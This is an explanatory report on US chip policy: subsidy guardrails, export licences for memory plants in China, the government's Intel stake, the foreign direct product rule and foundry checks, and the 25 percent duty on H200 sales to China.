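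Later estimates for TSMC's Arizona fab are close to that range. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer there cost less than 10 percent more than in Taiwan. Machines account for most of the cost of a wafer and cost about the same in both places, while labour accounts for very little. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that the company's chips from Arizona would cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan.

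The extra cost also lowers TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The company expects its new fabs outside Taiwan to reduce that margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, or roughly $3.5 billion on revenue of about $176 billion. It expects the reduction to grow to 3 or 4 points as more American fabs start up. TSMC can afford this with a margin of about 66 percent, and it can pass on some of the cost, because Wei has said that its prices will vary with where the chips are made (SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026)).

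For AI chips, even a 20 percent higher production cost may matter little to the buyer. If the logic die accounted for a tenth of a finished processor's price, making it in Arizona would add 2 percent to that price. Makers of cheap chips are much less able to absorb the increase.

### Who would buy the chips if China could not?

In 2025 about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue came from companies based in North America and less than a tenth from companies based in China. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar. AMD has tested its server processors there and plans to make a newer generation on the N2 process.

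Apple's number is a poor guide to the fab's capacity for AI chips, because phone chips are small. A wafer fits about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres but only about 60 H200 dies, which are 814 square millimetres each. Apple and Nvidia also compete for the same wafers, so the fab could not simply add Nvidia's orders to Apple's.

TSMC still could not meet demand in July, and Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it also has reason to be careful, because it would be left with empty fabs if demand fell short. Wei said he did not just add up his customers' forecasts, because the market shares they hoped to win came to more than the whole market. TSMC also sends staff to check that the data centres its customers describe are under construction and will have power.

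This answers the objection about lost Chinese customers for the fabs that will open in the next few years, but it is less reassuring for Intel. Chip designers cannot switch foundries quickly. Wei estimated that going from learning a new technology to producing in volume takes about five years. TSMC's long queue will therefore not fill Intel's fabs in 2027, although it gives designers a reason to start working with Intel now.

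The fabs without opening dates face more risk, because many of them would start production around 2030, when Wei's forecast ends. In a slump, TSMC could delay them, and the United States would get less capacity than announced. Selling to China might not help much, because in a worldwide glut TSMC would also have idle fabs in Taiwan and could fill Chinese orders there at lower cost. Tariffs and the preferences of American customers would do more to keep the Arizona fabs busy than access to China would.

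## What conditions come with the subsidies, and what do chipmakers ask in return?

A company that takes CHIPS Act money also accepts limits on what it may do in China. Without these limits, a grant for a fab in Arizona could free up the company's own cash to build another in Nanjing. Congress wrote the limits, known as guardrails, into the act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the subsidy programme, sets out the details in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). There are two guardrails, one for factories and one for know-how, and both are called clawbacks because the government can take its money back from a company that breaks them.

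### The limit on factories

For ten years after an award, the expansion clawback bars the recipient from any significant transaction that materially expands its chipmaking in a "foreign country of concern". These countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only China has a large chip industry. Chipmaking here includes producing wafers and packaging chips as well as running a fab. The ban also covers other companies in the recipient's corporate group, generally those linked by at least 80 percent ownership.

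An expansion of an existing plant is material if this figure exceeds 5 percent:

**Expansion = capacity added through new space or production lines ÷ capacity recorded in the CHIPS Act agreement**

The 5 percent is a total for the whole ten years, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Building a new plant always counts as a "material expansion". The September 2023 definition of that term mentioned only existing plants, so NIST revised it in December 2023 to include new ones.

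The rule is looser for older designs, called legacy chips, which include logic chips of the 28-nanometre generation or older and NAND flash memory with fewer than 128 layers. An existing plant that makes them can expand by almost 10 percent. A larger expansion, or a new plant, is allowed only if at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, goes into finished products used in China or another country of concern. Some specialised chips, such as those hardened against radiation for military use, never qualify as legacy chips.

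Suppose a company with a $2 billion award has a Chinese fab that can process 100,000 wafers a year.

| What the company does within ten years | If the fab makes 16-nanometre chips | If the fab makes 28-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a line for 4,000 wafers a year | Allowed | Allowed |
| Later adds a line for 3,000 more, 7% in total | Banned | Allowed |
| Adds lines for 12,000 in total | Banned | Allowed if the output passes the 85% test |
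| Builds a second fab | Banned | Allowed if the output passes the 85% test |
| Puts faster machines in the same space, with no new line | Not a material expansion | Not a material expansion |

The 85 percent test depends on where people use the final product. If the 28-nanometre fab's output is worth $500 million a year, at least $425 million of it has to end up in products used in China. A chip in a phone assembled in Shenzhen and sold in Germany does not count towards the $425 million. Chipmakers objected that they often lose track of their chips after selling them to a distributor. NIST replied that the companies could develop ways to track them.

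The company must tell the Commerce Department about a planned expansion even if it believes an exception applies. If it goes ahead with a banned expansion, it must repay the government its entire $2 billion award. In the example, an extra 3,000 wafers a year could trigger that repayment. The commerce secretary can waive some or all of it if the company signs and keeps to an agreement to reduce the security risk.

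How much this deters a company depends on the size of its award. TSMC would have to repay up to $6.6 billion, but SK Hynix would owe at most $458 million, which a large memory maker might be willing to pay for a profitable expansion. The CHIPS Act tax credit carries a similar ban for ten years after the subsidised property enters service. For companies building several fabs, the credit is worth much more than the grant, so they have more to lose by breaking its conditions.

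### The limit on know-how

The technology clawback bars a subsidy recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology involved raises national security concerns. Foreign entities of concern include any company based in China, any company at least 25 percent owned by the Chinese government or Chinese companies, and everyone on the Entity List. They also include Chinese citizens in China, but not those working lawfully in the United States or South Korea.

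The sensitive technologies include chips for quantum computers and many of the electronics that BIS already controls. The ban lasts for the term of the award. If a recipient breaks it, the commerce secretary must recover the full award, which is a stricter penalty than the one for factories.

Chipmakers won several exceptions when they commented on the draft. They can still take part in international standards bodies, share technology within their own corporate group, give customers technical help and license patents, which are public anyway. A foundry can also give a Chinese customer the information needed to design a chip that the foundry will make. NIST refused an exception for joint research using published information, because the partners might develop something new from it.

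Companies had less success with the thresholds for factories. Some asked NIST to raise the 10 percent limit for legacy plants to 15 or 25 percent, and others asked it to lower the 85 percent test to 50 percent. NIST rejected both requests because it worried that recipients would add to a glut of cheap legacy chips that could drive American producers out of business. But it agreed to define an expansion by new space and production lines, so companies could replace ageing machines without risking their awards.

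### Why the guardrails do not stop chip sales

The guardrails and export controls both limit what chipmakers do in China, but they work differently.

| | Guardrails | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies with a CHIPS Act agreement and their corporate groups | Anyone who exports controlled goods or technology |
| Finished chips | No limit on sales to China | Advanced chips need a licence |
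| A new production line in China | Banned above the thresholds | No direct ban, but the machines may need a licence |
| Sharing know-how | Banned for sensitive technology, with exceptions | Controlled technology needs a licence |
| Usual penalty | Repayment of the award | Fines, loss of export rights or prison |

Companies had worried that the technology clawback would block ordinary sales, since a chip comes with an implied licence to use the technology inside it. NIST added an exception to clarify that the clawback does not block these sales. The guardrails do not limit how many processors Intel can sell to China. Nvidia has no CHIPS Act award for factories, so the guardrails do not apply to it, and its sales of the H200 depend entirely on BIS.

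Complying with one set of rules does not excuse a company from the other. NIST deliberately made the technology clawback broader than export law, so a recipient with a BIS licence to share a technology in China could still lose its award for sharing it. A company can also stay within the 5 percent limit and still be unable to get the machines it needs.

### Samsung and SK Hynix lose their standing permission

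Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply with both the subsidy conditions and the export controls. Both companies have CHIPS Act awards for their American plants, and both make memory chips in China. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, in a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. These Chinese plants use machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the export controls of October 2022 could have stopped the two companies from replacing worn-out equipment.

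Washington at first exempted the companies' Chinese plants from its export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it made the exemption open-ended by expanding the companies' status as "validated end users", buyers that can receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Trump administration called this a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it on 31 December 2025. The companies now need one-year licences that limit how much equipment they can receive. The licences cover equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

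SK Hynix received its 2026 licence in December 2025 and was still negotiating its 2027 licence in early November 2026. The change gave the US government much more influence over both companies, because a fab cannot run for long without parts and replacement machines, and the companies now have to ask for them every year.

### An American factory in exchange for a licence

In October 2026, Reuters reported that SK Hynix would fund a new American factory only if Washington let it send more American equipment to Dalian. The equipment would go into Mod B, a building that SK Hynix finished in 2023 but never fully equipped because memory prices had collapsed. By 2026 memory was in short supply, and SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm, which sells the data-centre drives that use Dalian's chips, could sell every drive it made (TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the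 US* (2026)).

The American project was the $45 billion pair of New York factories that Solidigm has since dropped. Two people told Reuters that spending there could eventually have reached $100 billion. Solidigm met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At one meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared excited about the investment. But in late October, Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for expansion or upgrades. The department had neither granted nor formally refused the licence.

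SK Hynix disputed part of this account, telling Reuters that "no capacity expansion is being sought" at Mod B, according to *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026). This is true only if capacity means the size of the building. TechSpot points out that filling the empty space would still increase production, and a limit on China's chip output would achieve little if it ignored that.

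The guardrails would have been a separate obstacle. Dalian makes NAND with 192 layers, too many to count as a legacy chip, so the 5 percent limit applies. If a plant is still being equipped when the company signs its agreement, NIST can record the plant's planned capacity. If it did so for Mod B, SK Hynix could fill the building without breaking the limit, but if it recorded only the lines already running, adding a large new line would be a violation. Even then, SK Hynix would risk only its award, about 1 percent of what it planned to spend in New York, so the export licence was a much stronger constraint.

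### Why an investor can bargain over export policy

A company planning a $45 billion factory can choose where to build it, and Solidigm said it was considering sites around the world. The administration wants such investments and the jobs and publicity they bring. The same department also decides on the licences, and it can approve one without asking Congress for money or changing any published rule, which makes licences tempting to trade for investment. The benefits of a new factory are visible at once, while any harm from extra production in China would be gradual and hard to trace to one decision.

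SK Hynix said it needed the profits from Dalian to help pay for its New York project. Solidigm had hoped to raise money through a public share offering, but SK Hynix suspended that plan in October. Nam adds that the parent company has to pay for large projects in South Korea. But SK Hynix was earning record profits and had just pledged to return $75 billion to its shareholders, according to a Korea Times headline from late October. The tax credit would also have been worth $14 billion if construction had begun before the deadline and $40 billion of the spending had qualified. SK Hynix could therefore probably have built in New York without Dalian's extra profits, though perhaps not on terms it found attractive.

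There is a reasonable case for granting the licence. The plant belongs to a company from an allied country, and its chips store data rather than run AI models. Refusing it equipment during a shortage also sends customers to Chinese rivals such as YMTC, which became the third-largest NAND maker in the second quarter of 2026. But more production in Dalian would make the world more dependent on factories in China, which Beijing could interfere with in a crisis.

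The larger problem is that if one company could win a licence by promising a factory, Samsung and others would have a reason to hold back their own investments until they got similar terms. The government would then have to offer exceptions to its export controls, as well as subsidies, to get factories built. Kessler avoided this by refusing to give way, but the United States appears to have lost a large investment as a result.

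Washington can also pressure the companies through measures such as the annual licences and the threat of chip tariffs. This pressure may persuade SK Hynix to build something in the United States. But companies also learn from it that export rules are negotiable, which makes it harder to plan a factory that will take years to build and decades to pay off.

### The government becomes Intel's shareholder

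In August 2025 the government asked for a different return on its subsidies, a stake in Intel. It agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, just under 10 percent of the company. The government had already promised Intel all of that money: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The price was $20.47 a share, when Intel was trading at about $24.80. A few days later President Trump said he had "paid zero" for the stake.

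The government gave up some of its conditions in the new agreement. It dropped the construction and production milestones that Intel originally had to reach before each payment, and paid the $5.7 billion at once. It also ended the profit-sharing and clawback terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Intel says the amended agreement kept some restrictions, including limits on expanding in certain countries and on using the money for dividends or share buybacks. The limit on expansion still matters because Intel packages chips in Chengdu, and packaging counts as chipmaking under the guardrails.

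Lutnick argued that taxpayers should own part of a company they were paying to rescue. Unlike a grant, which is gone once the company spends it, shares can rise in value. One argument for paying Intel quickly was that it was short of money and is the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips. To discourage Intel from selling its factories, the government received the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business fell below 51 percent.

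The milestones were a more direct way to get fabs built than the government's shares in Intel. The shares gain value when investors expect higher profits, which could come from either building a fab in Ohio or cancelling it. Intel had postponed its Ohio project before the deal, and a shareholder with less than 10 percent of the company cannot make it build faster. The government also took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

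### Licensing a company the government partly owns

Intel gets about a quarter of its revenue from China, so export decisions affect the value of the government's shares in Intel. If a licence added $1 billion to Intel's market value, the government's stake would gain about $100 million. That is trivial for the federal budget, but the political incentive may be stronger, since the president has presented the rising value of the shares as a personal success. The Commerce Department both holds the shares and, through BIS, decides on the licences.

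The conflict also affects Intel's competitors. AMD sells processors in China too, and could reasonably wonder whether officials will treat its licence applications the same way as Intel's. Even if officials refused AMD a licence for sound security reasons, they might be unable to convince the company that Intel's share price played no part. Intel, however, warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could hurt its foreign sales and expose it to more regulation in other countries.

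The government's promise to be a passive shareholder limits its influence over Intel's board but does not reduce this conflict, which comes from the government's power over export licences. The other departments that review licence applications hold no Intel shares, so they provide some check. Moving the shares to an agency with no role in export control would be a better safeguard, although both agencies would still answer to the same president.

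## Does it matter for export law where a chip is made?

If TSMC made the H200 in both Phoenix and Taiwan, a seller would need the same BIS licence to send either chip to China, but US export law would apply to them for different reasons. The Phoenix chip is made in the United States, so US law covers it wherever it is resold. The Taiwanese chip is covered under the foreign direct product rule, which applies only because TSMC uses American technology.

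### How the foreign direct product rule works

BIS applies the rule in three steps:

1. It looks at how the factory made the chip. The rule can apply if the factory used certain American technology or software, or if its essential machines came from such technology. The chip itself need not contain any American parts.
2. It looks at what the chip is and who will receive it. One version of the rule covers chips above the performance thresholds, while others cover goods for particular customers, such as Huawei.
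3. If US law covers the chip, BIS looks at the destination and the buyer to decide whether the seller needs a licence.

The rule is decades old, but BIS first used it against a single company's chip supply in 2020. Putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 had stopped sales of American goods, but it did not cover some goods made abroad. Micron resumed some sales to Huawei that June after deciding that US export law did not cover the products, and TSMC kept making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, and in August it added chips that other companies had designed. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

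BIS then moved from one customer to a whole class of chips:

| Date | Foreign-made goods that BIS brought under US export law |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | Advanced AI chips for more countries, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere |
| December 2024 | More chipmaking equipment, and HBM for China |
| January 2025 | Advanced AI chips for any destination |

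Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a 2023 change that made the test depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have bought through a subsidiary in another country. The December 2024 rule went furthest on machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, a single American chip inside a foreign-made machine can be enough to bring the machine under US law.

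BIS extended the rule to all destinations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept that extension when it withdrew the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster points out. A German company can still generally buy a Taiwanese H200 for its own use without a licence, but to resell the chip to China, it has to apply to BIS for one.

### The same chip from Arizona and from Taiwan

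| | Made in Phoenix | Made in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Why US export law applies | The chip is American | TSMC made it with American technology |
| Selling an H200 to China | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Selling a chip too weak for the AI chip controls to a company on the Entity List | Needs a licence | Usually needs no licence, unless BIS has applied a special version of the rule to that company |
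| If the fab stopped using American technology | US law would still apply | The rule would no longer apply |
| Inspecting the fab | BIS can use its powers under American law | BIS needs cooperation from TSMC or Taiwan's government |

Moving production to Arizona changes little today for exports of powerful AI chips. It matters more for ordinary chips, where the export rules work against the subsidies. A company that sells phone or network chips to Chinese buyers on the Entity List has a reason to have them made in Taiwan, because fewer of those sales then need a licence.

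Most of the logic dies for AI chips made in Phoenix still go to Taiwan for packaging, which complicates the chips' legal position. If packaging there makes the die part of a new, foreign-made product, US law covers that product on account of its American parts only if they make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. A die worth a tenth of the finished processor's price would fall below that share, so the United States would need the foreign direct product rule to control the processor even though its die is American. BIS no longer allows the exemption for products below the threshold when the chips are bound for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote access. In other cases, the legal advantage of an American fab is incomplete until packaging also moves to the United States.

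The H200s that the US government has licensed for export to China fall under American jurisdiction for another reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that they pass through the United States for a security review and a tariff.

### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

The foreign direct product rule gave the United States authority over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, but it did not keep TSMC's chips out of Huawei's products. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC had made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered the dies as if for its own products. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

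John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million in an August 2026 letter to BIS (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committee had earlier counted nearly three million chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025), so TSMC received about $170 per chip. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC could face a $1 billion penalty, which matches the maximum civil fine of twice the value of the sales.

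US law already banned these sales, so wider jurisdiction would not have prevented them. The problem was that TSMC relied on what its customer told it. Sophgo could have placed the same order with a fab in Phoenix, because a foundry knows a die's size and the process it used but may not know what the finished product will be or who will buy it.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies now have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. "Advanced" means the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or any chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon (WSGR's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025)). Many phone and car chips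 also fit that description, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Who vouches for the chip | What BIS requires |
|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the company, or the company has temporary "authorized" status |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit |
| An outside packaging company | It is on BIS's approved list and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit |

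The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Designers with temporary status face additional checks and quarterly reporting. In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave designers until the end of the year to apply for full approval. Those that apply can keep that status for 180 days.

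A foundry can estimate the number of transistors without relying on the customer:

**Approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × total area of the dies**

TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, and the dies in Huawei's 910C measured about 665 square millimetres:

90 million × 665 = **about 60 billion**

Each die alone was therefore about twice the limit, and the 910C contained two. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could not have approved Sophgo's order just because the product was described as harmless. Checking the finished package also stops a customer from buying several small dies and having someone else join them into one powerful processor.

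A transistor limit is still an imperfect test. A designer could divide the work among several chips, each with just under 30 billion transistors, and connect them in a server. Each chip could pass, but the buyer would lose some performance because the chips would exchange data more slowly than parts of a single processor.

### Moolenaar's request

The foundry rule had a drafting weakness. It set out how foundries should classify a chip, but the requirement for a licence to send a restricted chip to every destination came from the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it needed no licence to send a die to an unapproved designer outside China, even if it had to presume the die was restricted.

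Members of Congress from both parties pressed BIS on the foundry controls in the summer of 2026. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, co-wrote a letter in June asking the administration to stop foundries from making AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas units. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote a letter in July citing a Politico report that the Commerce Department had rejected tighter guidance for chipmakers.

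In his letter of 6 August, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied to companies such as TSMC. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance saying that the worldwide licence requirement remained in force for foundries, or formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule, but he wanted to prevent another case like Sophgo's. The Commerce Department did not respond when Alper of Reuters asked about the letter.

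### What changed in November 2026

BIS settled part of the question on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and made the foundry checks stricter for designers in particular countries. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) explains that a foundry or packaging company can no longer vouch for a chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers connected with Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Only BIS approval or authorization of the designer can now overcome the presumption. Otherwise, the foundry needs a licence.

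This deals with the risk that a Chinese company will set up a front in Southeast Asia and order chips just below the transistor limit. It does less to stop a front company in a country outside these groups. BIS expects foundries to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but a customer that hides its Chinese owners well could still get through. Moolenaar's separate worldwide requirement would have been a stronger safeguard, because a foundry would have had to clear every advanced chip wherever the customer claimed to be.

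TSMC responded quickly and will stop some work at 16 nanometres and below for Chinese designers unless they obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most of these designers will have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) warns that the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

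Many of these chips pose little risk. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, was made on a refined version of TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Its 815-square-millimetre die was close to the largest that lithography tools can print, yet it had only 21 billion transistors. A single 16-nanometre die is therefore very unlikely to reach the 30-billion-transistor limit. Even so, a car chip that TSMC could once have cleared by packaging and measuring it now needs a licence because of who designed it.

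The rule will probably send some of this business to SMIC, which can make 14-nanometre chips. SMIC would earn more, but it might have to divide its scarce advanced capacity between the new customers and Huawei. South Korea could also lose orders, since six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are Korean, and small designers without approval had relied on them to clear their chips. Chinese designers cannot avoid the rule by ordering from Arizona, because the presumption also applies to exports from American fabs.

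### What an American fab adds

BIS can inspect a plant more easily in Phoenix, where its agents can demand records and interview staff under American law, than in Taiwan, where they depend on the company or the local authorities. This access would help BIS investigate a suspicious order but not necessarily identify one. In the Sophgo case, the wafers matched the customer's order, and the evidence came from researchers who took apart a finished Huawei product.

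An American fab also reduces reliance on a foreign government. Taiwan has cooperated so far, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list. A future Taiwanese government might be less willing to cooperate, especially under pressure from Beijing.

The third advantage is that the United States would keep jurisdiction over a Phoenix fab even if foreign fabs replaced their American machines. TSMC is unlikely to replace its machines soon, because an advanced fab uses many specialised tools and changing one can disrupt a process that took years to perfect. But the rule encourages foreign equipment makers to design their products without American parts, so this protection could have some value for a fab that will run into the 2040s.

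Jurisdiction has limited effect on a company that will not comply. In May 2025, BIS said that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been developed in violation of US export controls, yet Huawei has continued to sell them. TSMC obeys BIS because it needs American machines and customers. Its investments in Arizona give Washington more leverage, because American courts can reach those assets if TSMC breaks the rules in Taiwan. Making chips in the US may therefore strengthen American control over chips made in Taiwan as well.

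None of this stops buyers from diverting chips after a sale. A chip made in Phoenix and one made in Taiwan can go into identical servers, and a dishonest buyer can resell either. BIS has legal authority over both, but it still has to find out where they went.

American fabs may also need export licences for some foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Letting a Chinese engineer in Phoenix work on a controlled process might require an export licence, even though the CHIPS Act guardrails do not treat the engineer as a foreign entity of concern. Permanent residents are exempt. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on how the deemed export rules should apply to advanced chips. Stricter rules would better protect the technology but make it harder to staff the factories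 the government is paying to build.

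## What happened when Washington allowed sales in return for a share of the money?

In August 2025, the US government began asking Nvidia and AMD for 15 percent of the proceeds from licensed sales of their H20 and MI308 chips to China. For Nvidia's more powerful H200, it raised its share to 25 percent and collected the money through an import duty.

### From a refusal to a 25 percent share

In April 2025, BIS required a licence for the H20 and then rejected Nvidia's application. In August, it approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service, the change followed lobbying by Jensen Huang, who reportedly negotiated some of the terms with President Trump in person.

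Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. H20 sales probably raised little money anyway, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. AMD began shipping the MI308 in late 2025.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. A BIS rule on licences and a presidential proclamation imposing an import duty put this into effect in mid-January 2026. Neither document describes the bargain, because the BIS rule does not mention a payment and the proclamation does not mention China.

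### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If Nvidia asked to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, it would still face a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, a company has to meet these conditions:

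| Subject | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Availability | The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule |
| American supply | The sale will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American users |
| China's share | Exports to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of shipments to American customers |
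| Buyer | The chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer has described its physical security |
| Remote access | The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the applicant lists those based in China and seven other places |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory checks every shipment before export |

The availability condition stops Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The laboratory can test a sample from each shipment. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

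News reports often describe the 50 percent cap as half of all the H200s Nvidia makes, but the rule is stricter:

**Maximum exports to China = 50% × shipments of the same chip to American customers for use in the United States since its launch**

BIS measures both the US and Chinese volumes in total processing performance (TPP), which gives the same result as counting chips when all the chips are the same model. Suppose Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States and 500,000 in other countries. The rule would allow 500,000 for China, whereas a cap of half of all production would allow 1.5 million.

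Because the cap counts every American sale since the launch, it reflects past demand more than present supply. Even if American customers stopped buying H200s, Nvidia could still use the allowance it had built up. The supply condition is meant to deal with current shortages, but it protects only the applicant's own customers from delays. If Nvidia's Chinese orders used up memory that AMD needed, AMD's American customers could wait longer, and Nvidia would still meet the condition.

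### Which buyers BIS approved

By May 2026, BIS had reportedly cleared ten companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish licence records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

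The figures for individual buyers come from AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They cover both Nvidia and AMD chips, from December 2025 to May 2026.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 607,000 |

Tencent's total exceeds the 100,000-chip limit per company that the press reported in August, perhaps because the total includes AMD's products. The records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the records don't show that any were delivered.

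Mast's committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not automatically make a company a "military end user" under the export rules, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own conditions. But the approvals depended heavily on BIS's judgement of the buyer. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

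### The journey of one H200

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to Tencent for $25,000, a round figure for illustration.

1. **Taiwan.** TSMC makes the logic die and joins it to the memory.
2. **American customs.** The chip enters the United States. Its TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second put it within the range that the duty covers. The importer cannot claim an exception for American use, so it owes 25 percent of $25,000, or $6,250.
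3. **The laboratory.** Testers check a sample from the shipment against the specifications in the licence application.
4. **Export.** With a BIS licence, the chip leaves for China. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they send abroad again, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.
5. **China.** Tencent still needs Beijing's permission to bring the chip in.

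Every chip has to pass through the United States because BIS offers the easier review only for exports from there. If testing were the only reason for the detour, most of the shipment could stay in Taiwan, since only a sample has to be tested.

Companies can often avoid duty on goods in transit by handling them in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside the country for duty purposes. BIS seems to have ruled this out by requiring the tests to take place in the "customs territory of the United States".

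The duty equals a quarter of the proceeds only if Nvidia pays it out of the $25,000, which leaves the company $18,750. If Tencent pays it on top, the chip costs $31,250 and the government's share is 20 percent. The duty also applies to the whole value of a product that contains the chip. The duty on a server with eight H200s and a declared value of $280,000 would be $70,000, compared with $50,000 for the eight chips alone.

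### How much money has the government received?

The duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter would be about $600 million if the chips were all H200s and customs valued them at the sale price.

The true figure could be much higher, because the duty is owed when a chip enters the United States, even if the sale is never completed. At $25,000 each, the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. That is far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so the company had probably not yet counted most of them as revenue. If all of them passed through the United States as required, the importers would have owed $3.75 billion in duty. But customs may have accepted a value below the final price, which would reduce both estimates.

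### Can the government charge for an export?

The government had a legal reason to collect its share when the chips entered the United States rather than when they left. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A statute also bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences.

The 15 percent share of H20 sales is hard to reconcile with either rule, because the companies would pay it on exports and in return for licences. A company that needs a licence to make any sale has little freedom to refuse such a payment, which weakens any argument the government could make that Nvidia and AMD agreed to it voluntarily. It is also doubtful that the government can avoid a constitutional ban by making the payment a condition of doing business.

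The Constitution does allow user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to exporters. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of an export's value was a tax, because it did not match the exporter's use of the harbour. A 25 percent share of an H200's price would be even harder to present as a fee for reviewing a licence.

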